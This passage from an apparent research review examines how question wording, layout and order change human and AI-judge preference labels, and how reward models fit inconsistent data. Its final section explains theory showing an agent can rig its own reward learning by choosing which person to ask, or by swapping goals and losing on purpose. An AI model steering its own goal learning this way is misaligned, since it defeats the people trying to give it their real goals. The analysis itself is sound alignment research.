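Reversing the order of the questions for each tweet changed the share labelled hate speech by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. Splitting the questions between two screens raised the share labelled offensive by about seven points. When raters went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they used the second label less often, whichever it was. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round of labels.

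The layout also affected models trained on the labels. The model trained on one-screen data differed from the others in its predictions about offensive language more than the others differed among themselves. But models didn't perform better on test labels from their own layout than on those from other layouts, so there is little sign that each learned a distinct standard.

### Answers without preferences behind them

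Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers from raters don't reflect a preference. They place answers on a scale by how much each reveals about a person's values. Non-attitudes are at the bottom. People give these because the task demands an answer, even though they have no view. Constructed preferences are in the middle. People form these on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. Genuine preferences, at the top, stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, fit the person's related views and predict what the person does. The paper treats misread questions and similar failures separately, as measurement artifacts.

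Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of all these in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people score language models' responses in conversation. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers collected 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange with the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

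This classification is weak evidence about what the raters had in mind. The researchers based it partly on whether they could imagine a plausible preference about the content, so inconsistent scores for greetings counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a broader count, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%), but only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same response. In nearly all the others, the rater scored two different responses to the same prompt, which may deserve different scores.

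The second dataset is better suited to studying wording. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. Within these pairs, 16.7% of the raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

However, individual raters' scores can change a lot between wordings even when wording has no consistent effect. For two prompts about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, yet the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, as random errors would. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had different averages, 79.6 and 64.7. That looks more like a framing effect, although one prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other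 maximizing power output, so raters may have inferred different intentions. Both prompts in the third pair, about executives at Goldman Sachs, averaged 6.2.

The paper's most prominent claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by about 13 points. Both figures overstate the filter's effect. The 13 points is the gap in average ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

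The label changes come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of more consistent raters reversed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of less consistent raters reversed it on 11. The published 18.7% appears to combine the two comparisons (28 of 150). Filtering out inconsistent raters accounts for only 17 of the reversals, or about 11% of prompts. Labels also reverse more easily in this dataset than in most, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

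The measure of inconsistency has a deeper problem. It divides the variance of a rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as child safety, by the variance expected for a random selection of that rater's scores. But prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose two raters' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, but one rater gives five prompts on a theme scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while the other gives all five 90. The first rater counts as less consistent, even if they read more carefully, and also has a lower average. This could produce some of the reported link between inconsistency and lenient harm ratings.

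Ghafouri and colleagues also tested rewording directly, but their test adds very little evidence. It used only 15 people and two pairs of harm prompts, and only one pair showed a statistically significant shift. They report an average shift of 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 13% of participants changed a score by 15 points or more.

### Scores against direct comparisons

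An early attempt to measure format effects in feedback for language models was Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses, as well as direct comparisons in which raters could declare a tie. They then checked whether the scores implied the same result as the comparison. For 500 pairs judged by people, the two formats disagreed 59.4% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its table of results assigns that figure to GPT-3.5.)

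Most of this disagreement involves ties:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in scores only | 27.5% |
| Tie in direct comparison only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

A tie in one format doesn't necessarily contradict a winner in the other. A rater may give two good responses a 6 each because the scale has only seven steps, then pick the slightly better one when asked to compare them directly. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

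Raters also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit if only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between formats. The two calculations don't combine raters in exactly the same way, but they suggest that much of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of format.

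Bansal and colleagues also used feedback from GPT-3.5 to train one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. Each model picked the best of 64 responses to new questions, and people judged these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared responses directly, selecting with the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and selecting with the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave scores, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Training on comparisons therefore appeared better only when the judges also made comparisons.

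*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats using the same raters and items. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings through both comparisons and scores. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from scores. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and aesthetic quality, and the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

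Higher agreement doesn't prove that comparisons are closer to the experts' real preferences. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's comparisons into a single ranking before measuring agreement, which hides any cycles. Unlike scores, comparisons show only which of two paintings is better, not whether either is good, so the researchers fixed the scale using paintings that all the experts had scored similarly.

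### Changing the question on purpose

If the form of a question affects the answers, designers could try to get people to answer the way a preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. They taught participants how a vehicle gains and loses points, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

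People can reasonably compare them in at least two ways. One is to add up the points earned during each stretch, which researchers call partial return. The other is to judge how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones, which they call regret. A driver who picks up a coin while heading away from the goal may earn more points immediately but make worse decisions. Most RLHF methods assume that people compare partial return, but in these experiments regret better fitted the choices people made without training.

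Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions, each aimed at one model or the other:

- Displaying each stretch's partial return or regret while people chose moved their answers towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01 for both). The two intervention groups had 39 and 43 people, and the control group had 42. Designers can't use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the reward function already.
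- Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked in the game they trained on (p < 0.01 for both, with 10 people per group). When people trained on one game and then judged another, only the partial return training had a significant effect.
- Changing only the question had a small effect, with nine people per group. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which "reflects better decision-making" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly.

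In a follow-up with some randomness in the game and 10 people per group, neither new question significantly moved answers towards its intended model. The researchers wrote one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to favour a third model, but it significantly moved answers towards regret. The tests appear to compare individual answers instead of people, so with groups this small the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

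Still, the question-only experiment is the closest to ordinary data collection, where whoever writes the question can easily reword it and so have some influence over what the system learns. The two questions are different, so someone can consistently say that one path has better immediate outcomes and the other shows better decisions. The result therefore isn't strictly a framing effect, but it becomes a problem if developers treat the answers to either question as simply what people prefer.

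The experiment also can't show whether people have settled preferences before anyone asks about them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that each participant has a fixed reward function and that the interventions change only how the participant uses it. That assumption is reasonable in a game whose scoring rules everyone has just learned, but it is less obviously true when someone is judging whether a chatbot handled a political question well.

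### Errors, or preferences built during the asking?

One view is that a rater has a real preference and reports it with errors, some random and some dependent on wording or order. With enough data and a good model of the errors, a developer could recover the preference. The other view, which Slovic set out in 1995, is that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. The political scientist John Zaller similarly argued that people answer opinion surveys from whichever of their mixed considerations come to mind.

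Unstable answers can come from a lack of real opinions or from vague questions. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that Americans' answers to the same policy question, asked two years apart, were only weakly correlated, and concluded that many people had no real opinion. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same weak correlations among people with stable opinions. When he corrected for measurement error, the opinions looked much more stable.

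Repeating questions under more than one wording would give more information. Suppose a rater calls a response harmful 60% of the time under either of two wordings. If each answer is independent, any two answers will match 52% of the time, whether or not the wording changes. Now suppose the rater calls it harmful 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. The overall rate is still 60%, but two answers will match 60% of the time on average if the wording stays the same and only 44% of the time if it changes. Such a gap between the two match rates would rule out purely random error.

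A difference in answers between two wordings wouldn't rule out a real preference that one wording distorts. To test for one, researchers could show people both wordings and give them time to reconsider. People with a settled preference should tend to reach the same final answer whichever wording they saw first, while the final answers of people who construct a preference as they respond may still depend on the order. Researchers could also look at behaviour outside the survey, such as which of two assistants a person keeps using. A real preference should predict that behaviour even when the survey questions change.

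The evidence on framing effects is mixed. In a framing experiment by Kühberger and two co-authors, with real and hypothetical payoffs, the classic effect appeared only when the payoffs were larger. This counts against the idea that framing effects are careless errors, since people should take more care when more is at stake. But Kühberger also cites research showing that framing effects on product evaluations shrank or disappeared once people could try the product, as one would expect if experience gives them a firmer preference to report.

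How stable raters' answers are probably depends on the question. Survey researchers find that wording affects opinions more than reports of facts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. Critics of their position might suggest a more elaborate error model that includes the effects of wording, but it could only estimate those effects from data in which the wording varied. If all the raters read the same wording, collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of how people respond to that wording, but doesn't show whether they would answer the same way under another.

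Neither dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed can settle the matter. PRISM contains some repeated exchanges but no controlled changes of wording, while PluriHarms contains a few rewordings but nobody rated the same prompt twice.

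## What reward models and AI judges make of inconsistent feedback

Developers use AI judges as well as reward models to stand in for raters. AI judges are language models that usually read two responses side by side and pick the better one.

An AI judge that compares responses in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because its choices need not be consistent with each other. A reward model can't produce such a cycle for a fixed prompt, because it gives each response a score, but contradictory training data still affect how it ranks the responses.

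### Ranking by average win rate

Suppose a large group of raters compares three responses to one prompt, and 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. The majority preferences don't form a cycle, because A beats both B and C. But the percentages don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which would require 92% to choose A over C given the other two results.

If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.1 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B.

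This happens because the fit matches totals instead of individual pairs. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins, added up over its opponents, equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ over } j)$$

If the left side were smaller than the right side, raising $s_i$ would improve the fit, and if it were larger, lowering $s_i$ would. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average, A wins 60% and C wins 26%. B comes out ahead of A because its big win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so B must get the highest score.

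Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting method. Dong and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Anand Siththaranjan and two co-authors with connecting the Borda count to Bradley–Terry fitting.

The result of a Borda count depends on which other options are available. If developers draw both responses in each comparison at random from a pool, the ranking depends on each response's win rate against that pool. In the example, B ranks first only if C makes up more than about 26% of the pool. The pool often consists of responses from the language model in training, and training makes bad responses like C rarer. A reward model fitted to new comparisons could then rank A first, even though no rater had changed their mind.

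### Lost information and leftover disagreement

A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from it, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score. Dong and colleagues use this fact to split a reward model's excess loss, which is the gap between its average loss and the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve.

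For a given pair, let $p$ be the true share of raters who choose the first response, and let $q$ be the reward model's prediction. Let $\tilde{p}$ be the average of $p$ over all the pairs that look the same to the reward model. The excess loss is then exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{p} \,\|\, q)\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term measures the information that the representation loses. The second is the agreement cost, which remains when no scores can match the averaged preferences.

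Dong and colleagues illustrate the split with Condorcet's two-thirds cycle. Suppose A has one feature, B has another, and C has both. If the representation records only the first feature, A and C look identical. A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third of the time, so their average win rate against B is 1/2. Equal scores for all three responses match that average exactly. The agreement cost is therefore zero, and the lost information accounts for all the excess loss, about 0.057 per comparison between different responses.

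If the representation records both features, it distinguishes all three responses and loses no information. But the best-fitting scores are still equal, so the agreement cost is now 0.057. The extra detail has moved the whole loss from the first term to the second without changing any predictions. A rising agreement cost therefore doesn't show that a reward model is getting worse.

The theory also can't explain why the total loss on the joke, sushi and chatbot data was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. It assumes that a richer representation keeps every distinction in the coarser one. The reward model could then give the same scores as before, so adding detail cannot raise its lowest possible loss. An intermediate minimum must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the scores the model can give.

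Dong and colleagues prove that a similar split applies to direct preference optimization. They also show that neither the information loss nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to shrink over repeated rounds of training. The process stops changing only when every response the language model still produces has the same score. They call this degenerate because the reward model no longer ranks anything, but it could also mean that the language model always gives its top-scoring response.

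### Small differences and unnoticed ones

When raters split almost evenly between two responses, a Bradley–Terry reward model treats the responses as almost equally good. But one response might contain a serious error that most raters missed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes both cases with one formula for the log-odds of choosing A over B:

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

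Here $\Delta$ is how much better A is, as judged by someone who has considered everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta$ is the rater's attention to the difference. The default $\eta$ is the rater's tendency to pick one option regardless of quality, perhaps because it comes first or has a familiar format.

Suppose 73% of raters choose A, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. At least three very different explanations fit:

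| Explanation | $\Delta$ | $\beta$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and raters notice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but raters mostly miss it | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B is better, but habit favours A | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any values of the responses and any levels of attention, some set of defaults will fit the comparison data exactly. Neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind can resolve the ambiguity.

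The problem is less severe without defaults, because the majority's choice then shows which response is better, though not by how much. Majorities can form a cycle only if there are defaults or the raters disagree.

But uneven attention alone can produce the wrong ranking. The 60%, 60% and 88% above are rounded from an example of Xing's, in which the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Raters pay close attention when comparing B with C ($\beta = 2$), but little when comparing A with B ($\beta = 0.4$) or A with C ($\beta = 0.2$). The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted reward model ranks B above A.

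Low attention also makes data much less informative. Suppose two responses differ by one point and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. Xing's lower bound implies that the developer needs at least four labels if $\beta$ is 1, but at least 325 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

Other measurements, such as response times, might help to separate the explanations. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, but 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. This may not hold for chatbot responses, because a rater who overlooks a hidden error might choose quickly without noticing there was anything to consider.

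Xing also tested whether votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' responses, showed preferences that no set of scores could fit. The analysis excluded ties and rarely compared pairs, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only sampling noise (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06).

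The excess is small even if it is real, and single scores account for about 96% of the variation. Xing notes that pooling different voters and prompts could have caused the excess even if every voter was paying attention. The analysis also compares whole models across many prompts, so it can't measure how often cycles occur among responses to the same prompt.

### How scores change with wording

A reward model's scores can also change with irrelevant details of the text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open-source reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model processes as a unit, and the vocabularies contained roughly 128,000 to 256,000 of them.

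One reward model, built on Llama 3.2, scored "love" at 2.28, "Love" at 2.67 and "LOVE" at 3.25. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between "love" and "LOVE" would mean that 72% of people prefer the answer in capitals. The same model scored "freedom" at 3.36, so putting "love" in capitals nearly closed the gap between the two values. A second model from the same developer scored words like "love" and "wonder" above "freedom", which suggests that the choice of reward model can matter as much as the wording.

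Christian and colleagues then replaced "greatest" with "best" in the question, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated in all ten models. This is good evidence of stability, but most tokens are bad answers to both questions, so the correlation could be high even if some of the few good answers changed order.

Many tokens scored badly as answers to both the "best" and the "worst thing ever" questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A coherent evaluator could produce the same pattern, because a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question and a non-committal reply may be acceptable for both. Christian and colleagues compare the pattern to framing effects in people, but framing effects come from different wordings of the same question, and "best" and "worst" are opposite questions.

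Their other comparison with human framing effects is more relevant to data collection. When the question was positive, the reward models' scores usually distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. On average, this pattern reversed for the "worst" question, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. Developers typically ask raters which response is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful responses, but they didn't test this by training reward models on both kinds of question.

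They also found that reward models tended to give common words higher scores. For the "best" question, the effect was statistically significant in all ten models, but in only two after controlling for how positive each word was. For the "worst" question, the same control raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight. How common a word is therefore seems to affect some scores, but much of the apparent effect in the "best" question came from positive words being more common.

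Very little data may be enough to create this kind of bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that a reward model can develop a strong preference for certain formatting when biased examples make up less than 1% of its training data.

Earlier reward models also had the opposite problem of missing changes that mattered. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, paired similar questions that needed different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. Reward models built on LLaMa-7B, a small model from 2023, scored the right answer above the other question's answer only 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored 82.8%, but that figure comes from only three of the researchers judging 100 examples.

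A second test paired the same answer with different questions and compared the scores. The reward models were right 49.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of a defect. Standard training only compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't make scores comparable between questions. For example, adding ten points to the score of every answer to the RAM question would leave the training loss unchanged.

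### Cycles and position bias in AI judges

Judges that compare pairs can be inconsistent in more ways. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took groups of three language models and had an AI judge compare their responses to the same instructions. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. They then counted how often the three preferences violated transitivity:

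| Quality of models A, B and C | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were similar in quality, as one would expect if it sometimes had trouble telling them apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at almost the same rate however similar the models were, not far below the 25% that coin flips would produce.

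GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices depended heavily on position. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses reversed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, but it still produced some cycles even when all three preferences were the same in both orders, so position bias can't be the only cause of cycles.

It is harder to say how much position bias contributes to cycles. Cycles were more common when at least one preference depended on the order of the responses, but that comparison probably exaggerates the effect. When two responses are almost equally good, a slight position bias can reverse the choice, and a cycle is also more likely. Order-dependent preferences and cycles would therefore tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

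Showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the results gives a better estimate of its preferences than choosing one order at random. This reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Averaging cancels a strong position bias but leaves many preferences close to 50%, where tiny differences determine which response is preferred.

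Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles. Allowing ties increased both, although some of the increase in cycles may reflect how they are counted, since ties create more ways to violate transitivity.

Most of these inconsistencies disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the overall win rates among 20 language models contained no cycles, but they still didn't fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo rated its own responses level with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's responses beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo's responses would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they won 72% of the time.

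Such small discrepancies can matter for leaderboards, which often rank models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn, only 20% of the models had the same rank in every list.

Cycle rates also varied widely among other judges. In Jahan and colleagues' tests on long answers, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because Jahan and colleagues left out "not testable" triples and took a majority of three answers for each comparison.

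Swapping the order of the answers changed each judge's agreement with human choices by two percentage points or less. Order could still have had a large effect, because a judge could reverse many choices and agree with people about as often as before. Small character changes in important words lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.7%, compared with 2.6% for substituting synonyms. Some of the larger drop may be reasonable, since typing errors make an answer worse.

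A judge can also score responses one at a time, which prevents cycles as long as it gives each response a single score. Separate scoring may also make the judge harder to distract. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses each of four open-weight judges preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference changed about 35% of the time when the judges compared responses directly and 9% of the time when they scored them separately.

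A lower figure isn't automatically better, because a rewrite could improve a response and separate scoring might miss the improvement. Another of their tests avoids this problem. The judges had to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses in each pair followed them all, so a tie was the correct verdict. Separate scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges comparing the pair directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

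All of these judges are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo date from 2023 or earlier, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout are from 2025. Current judges may have quite different rates.

### Whether order effects mean indifference

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give one reason to expect lower rates. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Cycles and order effects both became rarer as models became more capable, with cycles falling below 1% in the largest models.

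Mazeika and colleagues argue that the remaining order effects are how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. For example, when GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in either order, and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders, which treats such choices as indifference, made a single utility scale much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

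But ordinary position bias would produce the same results. In Xing's formula, a default in favour of the first option decides the choice whenever the difference in value is too small to overcome it. Averaging over both orders would cancel that default and improve predictions, whether or not the model was indifferent.

Testing more closely spaced prices could help distinguish indifference from position bias. If GPT-4o is truly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should take $4,000 over the car. If it instead kept picking the first option at $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, position would be outweighing a real difference in value, because being indifferent at all three prices would mean being indifferent between $2,000 and $4,000.

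The low cycle rates don't contradict the higher ones for AI judges, because the comparisons were different. Mazeika and colleagues compared very different events, while Xu and colleagues compared responses to the same instruction and found more cycles when the responses were closer in quality. Larger models may well be better at both tasks, but a rate below 1% for choices between life events doesn't imply a similar rate for choices between two good essays.

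### Several orderings in one model

Newer models still show inconsistencies that order effects can't explain. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings of each question and presented each pair in both orders. When they analysed each wording and order separately, all seven models violated strong stochastic transitivity on every task tested (p < 0.01). The models included Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, both from 2026. None of the tasks involved judging chatbot responses.

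One model, GPT-OSS 20B, produced a clear cycle when choosing whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model uses different orderings in different answers, each consistent on its own. Together these orderings could produce a cycle, as those of Condorcet's three raters do.

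They estimated how many orderings each model needed, giving less weight to orderings the model rarely used. Qwen 3.6 35B needed about three for the moral dilemmas and one for jokes, while Gemma 4 31B needed one for the dilemmas and about three for jokes. People's answers to the dilemmas also needed more than one. The most common ordering, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives.

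This explanation works better for some models than others. One ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, yet it violated strong stochastic transitivity on those tasks too, so several orderings can't be the reason there. Some pairs may be harder to compare than others, as was true of the inmates' rectangles. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated between items.

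A second ordering may reflect confusion rather than a second set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three orderings to rank American cities by population, even though that question has a correct answer. Denver, which is 19th, came 41st in the most common ordering but third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. A developer who found the same pattern in a judge's moral choices would need further evidence, such as the model's stated reasons, to tell whether it had learned competing values or was confused about particular cases.

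## When an agent can influence which goal it learns

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model may be wrong, but it stays fixed while the system trains against it. If a system instead keeps learning what people want while acting on what it has learned, its actions affect what people tell it, and therefore which goal it learns. If some goals are easier to achieve than others, the system may score better by steering its own learning towards an easy one.

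In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can influence which goal it learns. In their model, a learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, based on everything the agent has done and observed. The agent then tries to maximise its expected score on whichever reward function it ends up with. This objective does not favour the goal that people really have over one that is easy to satisfy.

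### One learning rule, three priors

Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easier, so the banker goal pays 10 and the doctor goal pays 1. The child asks only one parent. Whether the child can steer the result depends on the child's prior, which is the probability the child gives to each possible pair of answers before asking:

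| Child's prior | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and asking either of them just reveals it. An uninfluenceable process always works like this. Each possible environment $\mu$ fixes the probability of each reward function $R$, and the agent is merely unsure which environment it is in. After a complete history $h$ of actions and observations,

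$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the child already knows that the parents will disagree, the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. The child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1. The learning process is riggable because the child's action changes which reward function the child learns on average.

When the parents' answers are independent, the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But no fact about the world settles the right career. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker goal while that world is still possible, so the correct goal in that world would have to be banker. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning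 makes the correct goal in that world doctor, which contradicts the first conclusion.

The child follows the same rule in all three cases, so a developer can't tell whether a learning rule is riggable just by reading it. That also depends on what the agent believes about the people it will ask. The "parents" could even be two wordings of a question that get different answers from one person.

### From uninfluenceable learning to the martingale property

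Suppose an agent has seen a partial history $h_m$ and will follow some policy $\pi$ until it has a complete history $h_n$. If the process is uninfluenceable, the probability it expects to give $R$ at the end is

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\, P(R \mid h_n) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu) \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\, P(\mu \mid h_n)$$

The inner sum on the right is the agent's average future belief in environment $\mu$. If its beliefs about the world are coherent, this equals its present belief, $P(\mu \mid h_m)$, whichever policy it follows. The whole expression is then

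$$\sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m)$$

which doesn't contain $\pi$. So the agent's expected future belief about its goal equals its present belief, and no choice of action can change that. Armstrong and colleagues define an unriggable process as one in which the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable.

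The condition has to hold for every policy. If the child knows that the parents disagree and has decided to ask the mother, the child is certain of becoming a banker both before and after asking. The child's belief doesn't change, but a different decision would have led to a different career. A learning process can therefore be riggable even when the agent's beliefs are coherent.

### Losing at chess on purpose

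Unriggability is weaker than it sounds, because it only constrains averages. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin flip decides which side an agent will play in a chess game, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the goals for heads and tails, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win.

White's victory is the goal with probability 1/2 whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent's goal is always for its opponent to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap the goals and then lose.

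Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, and hence the same optimal behaviour. It may need a larger set of possible environments and some odd goals. For the child with independent parents, the construction works as follows:

- If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.
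- If they would disagree, the goal is an equal mix of the two rewards.
- If both would say "doctor", the goal is 1.5 times the doctor reward minus half the banker reward.

A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers the first two cases equally likely, and their average equals the banker reward. But the first goal penalizes success as a doctor, and neither parent asked for that penalty.

The converse also applies to the chess player, so there is an uninfluenceable process for which swapping the goals and losing is optimal. Uninfluenceability ensures that the goal depends on facts outside the agent's control, but someone still has to make sure that they are the right facts.

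### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable learning allows stranger behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the parents disagree, and asking the mother now costs 1 point whichever career follows:

| | Score by banker goal | Score by doctor goal | Goal the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

Both goals rate asking the father one point higher. The child asks the mother anyway, because asking her leads to a score of 9 under the banker goal, while asking the father leads to a score of 1 under the doctor goal. The child would accept any penalty below 9 points. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. It means choosing one policy over another even though every reward function the process could produce rates every possible outcome of the first below every possible outcome of the second.

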